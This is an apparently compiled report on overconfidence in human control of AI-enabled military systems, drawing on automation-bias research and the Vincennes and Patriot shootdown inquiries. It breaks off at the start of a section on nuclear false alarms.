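# Overconfidence in human control of AI-enabled military systems

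## What control means, and what overconfidence in it means

Armed forces now use artificial intelligence to sift surveillance footage, propose targets, steer drones and rank a commander's options. Governments that adopt these systems usually promise that a person will make the final decision to use force. Overconfidence in human control is the belief that people will notice and stop a system's errors more often than they actually do. Someone who holds that belief will let a system run faster, and on more serious tasks, than the human checks on it justify.

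The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, gave a prominent version of the assurance in November 2026. He said Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Sky News Arabia's analysis, *تفاهم أميركي صيني.. هل يمنع الآلة من اتخاذ قرار القتل؟*, noted that Bessent gave no details of a written agreement, no definition of a major operation and no way to check that either side complies.

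The same analysis separates taking part in a decision from controlling it. If software gathers the intelligence, nominates the target and sets the time of attack, an officer's approval at the end can become a formality. Two months before that analysis, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

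For the assurance to mean what most listeners take it to mean, the person who decides needs five things.

- Information that does not come from the system. An officer who checks a proposed target against the same outdated satellite image that the software used will find that the two agree. Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins?* makes the point in general terms: where a person relies on the same inputs as the machine, oversight may be an illusion.
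- Time to use that information. Armed forces want these systems largely for their speed, and the seconds they save between detecting a threat and answering it may be the seconds in which somebody would have checked.
- Competence, meaning knowledge of the situation and of the system's usual mistakes. This takes longer to build than it seems. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a short and influential paper on industrial control rooms, mentions that operators of manually run plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.
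- Authority to refuse, in practice as well as on paper. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, describes targeting interfaces that set quotas and award points, which units can turn into more weapons. An operator there has every right to say no and a standing reason to say yes.
- An override that works. The order to stop has to reach the machine, and the machine has to respond before the harm happens.

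Meaningful human control is the usual name for the demand that a person have the knowledge, time and power to decide on the use of force, and not only a formal say. Hehir, an advocate at the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, wants binding law to require it. Knowledge, time and power can each be missing when the other two are present. For example, an officer with ample time and full authority still has very little control if everything she knows about the target came from the software.

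### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers describe a person's role in terms of a loop, the machine's cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the system acts without approval or supervision.

None of this began with AI. A fire-and-forget missile steers itself after launch, but a person has already decided what it should hit. Automated air defences go further and complete an engagement without human intervention, although only within a narrow envelope and on parameters that people set beforehand. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* draws both comparisons and argues that AI in targeting differs from them, because it moves into the judgment itself, at a speed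 that existing oversight never had to match. (The kill chain is the military's sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result.)

The labels describe an arrangement, but not how well it works. A person in the loop with four seconds and one screen may have less control than a person on the loop with a clear display and a slow process to watch. More human involvement is also not always safer. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots launching from an aircraft carrier. The Navy instructs them to keep their hands off the stick during the catapult launch, because the flight computer holds the right attitude better than they can and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The flight manual tells the pilot to stay "out of the loop" while closely monitoring the sequence, which in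 this report's terms is being on the loop.

An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets by itself, whereas decision-support software analyses intelligence, proposes targets or ranks options, and leaves the decision to a person. Public debate has focused on autonomous weapons, but assurances of human control are easiest to give, and hardest to test, for decision support. Such software has a human in the loop by definition, so a state could follow Bessent's formula to the letter even if its officers approved every proposal that appeared on their screens.

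### Control of a machine and control of a decision

"Control" also covers two questions: whether anybody can stop the machine, and whether the judgment behind an action really belongs to the person who signed for it.

The US Navy ran into the stopping problem in 2025, during tests of autonomous drone boats off California. Reuters reported that August that one boat had stalled and, while officials scrambled to fix a software glitch, a second boat hit its side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. In a separate test some weeks earlier, a support boat was towing another autonomous vessel when the vessel suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. He was rescued and declined medical attention. Hehir says the autonomous vessel was beyond human control for three minutes. An unnamed person with direct knowledge blamed a mixture of software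 failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the external software that directed them. The Navy and both boat builders declined to comment, so this explanation rests on that one source. The physical events are better documented, since Reuters obtained and verified video of the collision. In both tests, the boats did things nobody wanted even though people were present and paying attention and no one had misjudged a target.

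A person can lose control of a decision even when every switch works. Stanford FSI attributes this to what it calls choice architecture. A system that determines how many options a person sees, and which ones, can steer that person towards a choice they would not have reached alone, often without their noticing. An officer who picks the best of three proposed targets has made a real choice, but the software determined how many targets she saw and which ones. She can cancel the strike at any moment, but she will do so only if she has some reason to think she should, so the first of the five conditions, independent information, matters most here.

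### Overconfidence as a gap between two rates

Overconfidence in control is easier to reason about as the difference between the share of a system's errors that someone believes reviewers catch and the share they actually catch.

Take an invented case. A decision-support system makes 1,000 recommendations, and 50 of them are wrong. The commander thinks that the reviewers catch 90% of the errors, so he expects 5 to get through. If the reviewers in fact catch 30%, then 35 get through, seven times as many as he has planned for. In symbols, with N recommendations, an error rate e and a catch rate c, the number of errors that pass is

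N × e × (1 − c)

and the number that takes the commander by surprise is N × e multiplied by the gap between the believed and the true catch rate: here 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.6, or 30.

The commander in this example judges the machine correctly, and may know its 5% error rate exactly, but he overestimates how many of its errors people will catch. The number of unexpected errors grows with the number of recommendations. With 10,000 recommendations at the same rates, he expects 50 errors to pass, but 350 do.

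Experience may not correct the commander either. Suppose the reviewers reject only recommendations that are wrong, and he sees 15 rejections. Because he believes they catch 90% of errors, he infers that the system made about 17 and that one or two slipped through. He now overestimates the software and has no reason to lower his opinion of the reviewers. He would learn about the other 35 errors only from evidence outside the review process, such as an investigation of what the strikes hit.

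A second reviewer is the natural remedy, but how much one helps depends on whether the two reviewers miss errors independently. If each independently catches 30% of errors, together they catch 51%, but if the same picture on the same screen misleads them both, they still catch only 30%.

### Four groups, four beliefs

Operators, commanders, policymakers and publics stand at different distances from the checking, so each can be wrong about it in a different way.

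An overconfident operator is mistaken about her own attention and remembers checks she did not make. Mosier, Skitka and Heers put airline pilots through simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. They found that pilots describing their decisions afterwards were likely to "remember" cues they had expected to see but that had not been there. An operator's sincere report that she verified a target is therefore weak evidence that she did.

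Commanders mostly see signs that procedure was followed, such as a reviewer in place, a ticked box or a complete log. Bainbridge observed in 1983 that industrial plants required operators to write down readings to keep them attentive, but that people could write down numbers without noticing what they were.

Policymakers are further from the systems and rely on documents. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, although a 2021 Pentagon memo on responsible AI encourages this, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Officials on four said that their project's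 requirements did not align with the memo's tenets. In February, only three of the ten posts the Pentagon had authorised for the office that helps teach the guidelines were filled. The sample was small, some projects were at an early stage, and most teams had taken at least first steps towards the tenets. Still, a legislator who had read only the memo would have believed there was more monitoring than the people building the systems could confirm.

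The public hears little beyond the assurance, and has no way to learn how long a reviewer spends on each target or how often a reviewer rejects one. The public isn't necessarily overconfident; Hehir describes growing public unease over the use of AI in the war in Iran. But people who take comfort from "a human being involved" are assuming that the five conditions are met.

### Why reviewers miss errors

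Psychologists have studied people who supervise machines since well before the current generation of AI. Their central concept is automation bias, which covers two kinds of error. In an omission error, the person misses a problem, despite evidence of it, because the system did not flag it. In a commission error, the person follows a wrong instruction from the system without checking it, or despite visible evidence against it.

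The psychologist Linda Skitka worked with Kathleen Mosier, a researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 undergraduates on a simulated flying task. The students kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when their aircraft passed points on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could fail, but said that the gauges and the map never would.

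The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. In the terms of the worked example, unaided students caught 97% of the unannounced events, while aided students caught about 59% of them and only about 35% of the wrong instructions.

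The participants were students earning course credit, and soldiers may defer more or less than they did. Other experiments have examined that question. But the set-up favored the human reviewer, because the correct information was on the same screen and everybody knew which source to believe.

The students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events against 84 for the others. A force could therefore be right to adopt such an aid and still be badly wrong about how well people catch its mistakes. The students also underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when the true figure was 94%, so a low opinion of a system does not guarantee that a person will check it. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task tended to make more errors. Similarly, Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who felt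 personally accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, though the researchers' attempt to impose accountability from outside had no significant effect.

A related idea is automation complacency, which means checking a system less because it has usually been right. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not eliminate it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, give the example of Tesla's president, Jon McNeill, who tried Autopilot in 2016 and wrote that he had grown so comfortable with it that he drove past his exits while absorbed in emails and calls. He added that he knew this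 was not a recommended use.

Bainbridge had explained why the problem is built into the job. Engineers automate a task because a computer does it better than a person, then ask the person to check that the computer is doing it properly. Even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. Their skills also fade with disuse, so when something goes wrong and they have to take over, they are less able than when they did the work every day, even though the situation calls for unusual action. And if the computer weighs more factors, faster, than a person can, nobody can follow its reasoning in real time, so the monitor can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. She concluded that the monitor "has been given an impossible task".

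The reviewers' catch rate can therefore fall as the system improves. Suppose an upgrade cuts the errors in the invented example from 50 to 10, and the reviewers, who now see an error only once in a hundred cases, relax until they catch just 10% of them. Nine errors pass instead of 35, so the arrangement is safer, even though people can hardly be said to control it any more.

The illusion of control is another possible explanation, but a weaker one. *The Illusion of Control* (Langer, 1975) defined it as an expectation of personal success higher than the objective odds warrant. Langer predicted that people would feel it when a game of chance looks like a game of skill, and tested this by having them cut cards against a nervous or a confident opponent, or by letting some of them choose their own lottery ticket. By analogy, the act of choosing might itself make an officer who clicks "approve"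 feel in command. But Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), who expected to confirm the effect of choice, found that it rarely occurs in well-controlled experiments. Where it did occur, they attributed it to beliefs that some participants already held about the options. It seems unwise to rely much on the illusion of control here, and a commander can be wrong about his reviewers without it, simply because nobody has counted what they miss.

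### The opposite error

People also reject advice from machines even when it is better than their own judgment, which is called algorithm aversion. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation*, had already described both misuse of automation (relying on it too much) and disuse (neglecting it). Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual.

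Reviewers with an aversion to the system may catch more errors but also reject more sound recommendations, so a high catch rate is not enough to show that control is good. A reviewer who rejected half of the 1,000 recommendations by tossing a coin would stop about 25 of the 50 errors, a better catch rate than the 30% in the example. He would also reject about 475 sound recommendations, and in air defence one of those may be to shoot down an incoming missile. The aim is calibrated trust, which matches how often the system is right in the conditions at hand.

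Opinions differ on how far an organisation can prevent automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it. Skitka's second experiment, with 144 students, gives slightly more reason for hope. Some students were taught about two kinds of error: following the aid's wrong instructions, and missing problems it didn't flag. They followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, against 3.84 after ordinary training, but the teaching did not reduce omissions. Adding a second crew member, telling students they must verify what the aid told them, and displaying the word "Verify" beside each directive made no difference to either kind of error.

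Kahn calls the human in the loop a "false sense of security" but thinks that armed forces may manage the risk better than commercial firms do, because they control their users through testing, doctrine and rigorous training. That is plausible, and a force could test it by planting known errors among a system's recommendations during exercises and counting how many its reviewers stop. It would have to plant errors sparingly, because Bainbridge warned that artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert teaches them to distrust it.

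## Two air defence systems: Aegis in 1988 and Patriot in 2003

An air defence crew may have only a minute or two to decide whether a dot on a radar screen is an attacker or an airliner. Software has done much of that job for decades, and official inquiries have examined some of the accidents in detail. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which carried the Aegis system, shot down an Iranian passenger plane. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British jet and an American jet.

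### How the systems track, classify and fire

Aegis is a naval system and Patriot a land-based one, but they work in much the same way. A powerful radar detects an object, and the software follows it as a "track" with a position, course, speed and altitude. The crew or the software then classifies the track as a friend, an unknown or an enemy. If the track is a threat, the system can guide a missile to it. Aegis can do this for more than 100 targets at once, according to Davidovic (2022), in *What’s Wrong with Wanting a “Human in the Loop”?*

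Radar alone often can't identify an aircraft, and the radar operators on the Vincennes could not tell how big one was. Both systems therefore also use identification friend or foe (IFF), in which the defender sends a radio query and a transponder on the aircraft replies with a code. Any aircraft can reply in Mode III, the civilian mode. Mode II is for military aircraft, and Mode 4 is encrypted. A correct encrypted reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but no reply could mean an enemy or a friend with a broken transponder.

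Both systems let their crews choose how much of the work to automate. The table follows a comparison by Kahn and colleagues, whose study of automation bias was mentioned earlier.

| Aegis setting | Patriot setting | What the software does | What the crew does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | Manual identification | Tracks the object | Decides what it is and whether to fire |
| Identification doctrines | Automatic identification | Also labels it friend, unknown or hostile | Decides whether to fire |
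| Auto SM | Semiautomatic engagement | Also picks out threatening targets | Fires by hand |
| Auto-Special | Automatic engagement | Fires at whatever meets the set criteria | Can halt the engagement |

A human is in the loop in the first three rows and on the loop in the last. Davidovic explains that an Aegis commander can choose different settings for different types of threat, so part of the control happens long before any aircraft appears.

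In 1988 the ship's captain turned the firing key himself. The Patriot crew that hit the British jet in 2003 also decided to launch. Both accidents therefore happened with a person making the decision to fire, as officials usually promise.

### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai, 27 minutes late, from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Seven minutes later, the Vincennes shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

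Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the investigation, and his report forms the main part of the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The evidence is unusually good because his team could compare what the sailors remembered seeing and saying with Aegis's second-by-second recording of its radar and computer data. The table below gives local times and distances in nautical miles from the ship.

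| Time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported or later recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | Aircraft detected at 47 miles, replying in Mode III | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, Mode III only | The identification supervisor announces a Mode II reply and a possible F-14 fighter |
| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells its task force commander that it will fire at 20 miles unless the F-14 turns away; one officer calls out that it may be a commercial aircraft |
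| 10:22 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet, climbing | Some of the crew remember it starting to descend |
| 10:23 | 14 miles, 12,000 feet, 382 knots | The captain's air warfare adviser hears continuous reports of falling altitude |
| 10:24 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet, 385 knots | The missiles launch; one operator recalls 7,800 feet, 445 knots and descending |

The F-14 label came from the way the identification supervisor's IFF indicator worked. Just after take-off, he selected the airliner's symbol on his console and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol moved towards the ship, but the area that the separate indicator was querying stayed over Bandar Abbas until he moved it by hand. The indicator picked up a code that US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. Fogarty thought the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, with unusual atmospheric conditions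 carrying its signal out to the ship. The main Aegis computer never attached this code to Flight 655, but the supervisor announced it over the ship's internal circuit, and another crew member tagged the track "F-14" on the large screens that the captain and his senior officers used.

The reports of a descent are harder to explain. They came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, a sailor who kept the officers informed about air tracks. The captain received correct altitudes until the aircraft was about 15 miles away. The coordinator then began to report that it was descending, repeated this whenever the circuit was free, and was shouting by the end. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, wrote in his comments on the report that the coordinator's own display would have shown a steady climb throughout.

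Fogarty had asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist for advice, and they suggested that the coordinator's error was a case of scenario fulfilment. A person under stress who has settled on one account of events may reject data that contradict it and misperceive other data to fit it. The coordinator was convinced that an F-14 was beginning an attack, and an attacking fighter might well lose height. He had queried the aircraft again after the F-14 report and received only the civilian mode in reply, but this did not change his mind.

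The idea fits the facts, but nobody could test it. The two specialists arrived after the formal hearing had closed, and Crist wrote only that the concept could apply. Fogarty also listed more ordinary possibilities. The coordinator may have called out distances that his listeners took for altitudes, or he may have mixed up the two figures on his display. Because the distance shrank as the aircraft approached, either mistake would have sounded like a report that it was descending.

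The timeline in the Department of Defense report allows another explanation. The Vincennes first reported the airliner to other ships as track 4474, which was later renumbered 4131. At 10:22 an operator called up track 4474 for five seconds, but by then that number belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. Anyone who used the old number would have read out the wrong aircraft's figures. Fogarty ruled out two aircraft having shared a number at the same time, and the published findings do not show that this mistake misled anyone, so the explanation remains speculation.

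Sailors probably came to remember some of the false altitudes only after the event. Aegis recorded the aircraft at 7,800 feet as it fell towards the sea, 33 seconds after the missile hit it. Sailors remembered this figure as the altitude before they fired, much as the airline pilots in Mosier's experiment remembered cues that had never appeared.

### The checks on the ship and above it

Captain Will Rogers had tried to strengthen the human side of his air defence by seating his best air warfare officer next to him as an adviser. A less experienced officer took over the adviser's usual post. Department of Defense investigators found that this had weakened the checking of information. The adviser had to relay reports by radio, which left him less able to assess the aircraft himself, and Crist thought his replacement's inexperience had deprived the ship of a second check. The adviser passed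 on the reports of a descent without looking at the readout on his console, which showed the altitude rising. He later said he'd had no reason to doubt the men who made the reports.

Three others on watch also believed that the aircraft was descending. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that it was unclear whether they had reached this view independently. If they had all heard it from the coordinator on the same circuit, their agreement did not corroborate his report.

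Approval from a superior was also a weak check. Rear Admiral Anthony Less, the task force commander, agreed to the plan to fire but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. He had no usable live data link and could not check what the ship told him. Fogarty attributed Less's agreement partly to his confidence in the captain and in Aegis. Less therefore trusted the ship's report partly because he trusted Aegis, even though Aegis's own data contradicted it.

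The ship's crew warned the aircraft repeatedly but got no reply. Fogarty thought the airline pilot was probably too busy after take-off to monitor the emergency frequency. The warnings also didn't make clear which aircraft they were for, and one on the military frequency was addressed to an "Iranian F-14", which an airline pilot was unlikely to think meant him.

Recent experience made matters worse, because it would naturally lead a crew to assume that an aircraft worth challenging was a military one. In the month before the accident, US ships in the task force had issued 150 challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military planes and only two to commercial ones. But at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through the area's air traffic centre in a single week that July, and crews had challenged only the tracks that worried them, so the record was weak evidence of how often an airliner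 might look suspicious.

On the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, two of the crew thought the aircraft was an airliner carrying pilgrims. They later said that they had told their tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it. Their captain judged that the aircraft was no threat because its course would not bring it close to his ship, it was emitting no military radar signals, and an F-14 had little ability to attack a ship. People could therefore interpret the evidence correctly at the time, although the Sides was under less pressure and her crew might not have done better aboard the Vincennes.

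The senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that this one piece of information had settled the matter. He wrote that an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still attack, and that without the F-14 label it would have remained "unidentified, assumed hostile", which obliged the captain to treat it the same way. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the ship's computers.

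If Crowe is right, the misread number was only part of the problem. A check can prevent a mistaken strike only if some result would persuade the person to hold fire, and the officers had a reason to discount almost every sign that this was an airliner. An attacker could use a civilian code. The aircraft was inside an air corridor, but corridors covered more than half of the Gulf, and the aircraft was three miles off the centre line. Still, Crist's view seems more plausible. Rogers had planned to shoot at 20 miles but held fire because he lacked electronic evidence that this was a fighter. He was still weighing evidence when the first report of a descent reached him, only 20 to 30 seconds before he decided.

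The investigators belonged to the armed forces they were investigating. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* reports that the Pentagon cleared the crew while acknowledging that they had misinterpreted the Aegis data. Crowe mainly blamed Iran. The ship had told Flight 655 that the ship was in international waters, but ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014) places the ship in Iranian territorial waters. These disputes are relevant to who was responsible, but they do not affect the recorded altitudes.

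The mistaken account also reached the public. Crowe first announced that the aircraft was diving, was flying at more than 500 miles per hour, and was outside its usual air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Fogarty found all three claims wrong.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Late on 22 March 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning to their base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. A US Army Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw a symbol on their screen indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query, received no reply and fired. They hit the second Tornado, which had just begun its descent towards the base, and killed its pilot and navigator.

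The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of a British board of inquiry. Patriot's software had applied its criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles as written, and the crew had obeyed the rules of engagement. But the criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world, which made them so broad that a Tornado coming in to land met them. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have.

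IFF should have prevented the mistake, but it failed in two ways. The Tornado's encrypted Mode 4 had passed a test before engine start, but the board found no firm evidence that it had answered any query during the flight. The most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show. There were procedures for flying with a broken transponder, but the crew could use them only if they knew it was broken. All coalition aircraft in Iraq also used an unencrypted mode, Mode 1, but the Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for it.

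The Patriot software already counted the lack of an IFF reply as one sign of a hostile missile. When the crew got no reply to their own IFF query, they therefore learned little that the computer had not already taken into account, though the query may have felt like an independent check.

The Patriot crew could not see better information that was available elsewhere. Their battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The Ministry of Defence summary describes this as operating "autonomously", meaning that the crew had limited contact with headquarters, not that the machine was acting alone. The board thought that with a fuller picture of the airspace, the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft without a working IFF.

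The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the track when the Tornado's flight path changed. But they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had focused on generic threats rather than on false alarms or threats specific to Iraq.

The second shootdown, in April, killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18, whom Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names as Lieutenant Nathan White. In a third incident, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*, a Patriot battery mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which responded by bombing the battery's radar.

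The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. SpaceNews reported that the board concluded the batteries had too much autonomy and their operators should have played a greater role in choosing targets. The board also criticised poor combat identification and the failure to combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. Kahn and colleagues add that the board traced the accidents to a chain of human and mechanical failures.

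The same panel called Patriot a "substantial success" in the war. According to Aviation Week's *DSB sees three main shortfalls in Patriot missile system*, the system engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. Two friendly aircraft are a lot by comparison, since they made up 18% of the eleven targets.

This can happen even if the software rarely misclassifies an aircraft. Suppose, hypothetically, that friendly aircraft make 5,000 flights past the batteries and the software mistakes one in 2,500 for a missile. It classifies 99.96% of the friendly flights correctly but still produces two false alarms. There were only nine real missiles in the whole war, so those two would be a large share of all the alarms. A crew who knew only the software's accuracy would badly overestimate the chance that the next alarm was real.

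### How the Army and the Navy organised control

Kahn and colleagues trace the Patriot crews' trust in the system to its successes in the 1991 Gulf War, official guidance, and training. Under Army guidance from 2002, the automatic engagement mode was the default, partly because a ballistic missile leaves crews so little time to decide. Critics said the training drilled crews in routines when it should have exercised their judgment.

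In some of the 2003 incidents, the battery was in semiautomatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement of a misidentified track. One researcher described Patriot operators as "nominally in control" while in practice they had ceded responsibility to the machine. Another argued that a semiautomatic system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. On that view, there is no practical difference between the last two rows of the first table when the crew is badly trained. It also means that giving operators a greater role, as the Defense Science Board wanted, would achieve little unless they had the training and information to use it.

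In the same comparison, the Navy tended to rely more on people. Several qualified officers and sailors help identify an Aegis track, and they can do it by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. Training material warned them that the equipment could fail and stressed their responsibility. Kahn and colleagues conclude that two organisations can use very similar automation in very different ways, and that neither approach rules out a disaster.

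This seems right, but the comparison can't show which service had the safer arrangement. The accidents happened 15 years apart, in different kinds of fighting, and the study does not count how often either service's crews decided correctly. One of its Navy documents also complicates the contrast, because it suggests that sailors may distrust their equipment and still be quick to shoot. This training manual from 1991, three years after the Navy shot down Flight 655, tells sailors that their IFF equipment may be faulty and that they should get as many aircraft as possible to look at a contact that does not reply. But if time is short and no correct reply comes, they must assume that the contact is an enemy. Under that rule, a Navy crew might well have fired on the Tornado too.

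### Did the Vincennes crew overrule a correct machine?

The two cases show that a human check does not by itself make a system safe. People often present them as opposites, with the Patriot crew trusting a machine that was wrong and the Vincennes crew overruling one that was right, but that contrast oversimplifies the cases.

Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian, which goes further than the investigation did. Crowe wrote that no one had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type, and that this remained a matter for human judgment. Aegis held the correct altitude and civilian code, but an attacker could have sent that code too. The ship's IFF indicator also picked up the misleading Mode II reply and did not clearly show the supervisor that it came from somewhere else.

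"Overruled" is also too strong, because overruling a machine means knowing what it shows and rejecting it. Rogers was watching the gunboats, and he habitually left the detailed readouts to operators he considered better trained to use them. The large screens could not show altitude in real time, so he got it from people, and their reports replaced the data without anyone having to argue against the data. Of the things listed earlier, he had the authority to refuse and a working firing key, but no information of his own and very little time. The Patriot crew were in much the same position.

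Like the coin-tossing reviewer in the previous section, people can add errors as well as catch them. When a system is usually right, even a low rate of added errors can cancel the benefit of review. Suppose a system makes 1,000 classifications and gets 1% of them wrong. Reviewers who catch 30% of these errors prevent three. If they also change a fraction f of the correct classifications to wrong ones, they add 990 × f errors, so the review does more harm than good once f exceeds about 0.3%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured f for an air defence crew in combat. The Vincennes case shows that f is not zero, even for a crew that the Department of Defense investigators considered well trained.

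This doesn't mean the machine should decide alone. The Patriot software misidentified the Tornado, and nobody knows what Aegis would have done about Flight 655 in its automatic setting, because that would have depended on the criteria people had set.

### The argument from speed

The usual argument for automated air defence is that it has to act before anyone can deliberate. Flight 655 was approaching at five to six miles a minute. Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, and he spent most of that time dealing with the gunboats. Crowe argued that no commander could have both protected his ship and cleared up every ambiguity in the time available.

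The philosopher Davidovic argues more generally that it is a factual question whether a system works better with a person in the loop, and that some systems that must respond at superhuman speed may work worse with one. If so, it is hard to justify keeping the person there on safety grounds. People can exercise judgment earlier, when they design and test the system or choose its settings.

This is a good argument against asking people to deliberate when they have no time, but a weaker excuse for these two accidents. The Vincennes crew needed only to glance at the right display to check the altitude. The Patriot crew might have avoided the shootdown by waiting, though waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real.

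Moving human judgment to an earlier stage helps only if someone exercises it there. The British board found Patriot's classification criteria much too broad, even though the people who wrote them did not face a one-minute limit. Earlier decisions also contributed to the shortage of time. Crowe noted that the long range of the Aegis radar normally gives a crew extra time, but that this advantage can shrink badly when a ship operates close to an airfield. He still thought the deployment was right, because Aegis cruisers were the best defence against Iran's Silkworm anti-ship missiles.

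Davidovic's second worry applies to attempts to fix the problem with better displays. When operators in tests fail to reach the right answer, developers change the screens or the training until the operators get it right. This makes the system more accurate, but it makes the operator's agreement weaker evidence of independent judgment. A clearer altitude display would surely have helped the crew of the Vincennes, but a clearer display would not have helped the Patriot crew, because theirs was already clear and the information on it was wrong.

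### What changed afterwards

The US defence secretary approved Fogarty's recommendations, as Crist and Crowe had amended them, and sent them to the Navy for action. To address the design faults the investigation had exposed, the Navy was to reassess whether the large screens could show altitude and look for a way to make the IFF indicator follow the selected track. Crowe wanted the screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and commanders to have a way to separate crucial information from the rest. Fogarty also proposed more realistic training, such as missile exercises in which some drones would fly like airliners and send civilian codes.

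Fogarty recommended no change to the rules of engagement. He proposed that warnings quote the aircraft's IFF code so that pilots could tell which aircraft was being addressed, but Crist considered the existing revised wording adequate. Crist issued a letter of censure to the air warfare adviser for failing to verify what he told the captain. Crowe recommended dropping it, and the defence secretary ordered its withdrawal.

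After the Tornado was lost, the head of RAF Strike Command called for an IFF check between every aircraft and a control authority after take-off, and for a cockpit warning of every kind of IFF failure. In May 2004 the Ministry of Defence said it was implementing the recommendations. These measures make it less likely that a friendly aircraft will fail to respond to IFF signals without its crew knowing, but they don't change how a Patriot crew interprets a missing response.

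After the Defense Science Board's review, SpaceNews reported that the Pentagon still had to do more to reduce the risk of shootdowns. The panel called the underlying problem "not exactly a surprise", as quoted by Arms Control Wonk, and said it was puzzled that the deficiency had never attracted enough support for a robust fix.

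## Nuclear false alarms and the promise of a human decision

Armed forces have also used computers for decades to warn of a nuclear attack. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine, radars track the missile in flight, and computers pass the results to officers, who judge whether an attack is happening. In 1979 and 1980, American computers several times falsely reported Soviet missiles, and in 1983 a Soviet system falsely reported American missiles. Each time, the people on duty correctly disbelieved the warning. These cases are some of the best evidence that human control can work, so the officers' reasons for doubting the warnings matter.

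### November 1979: a test that looked like an attack

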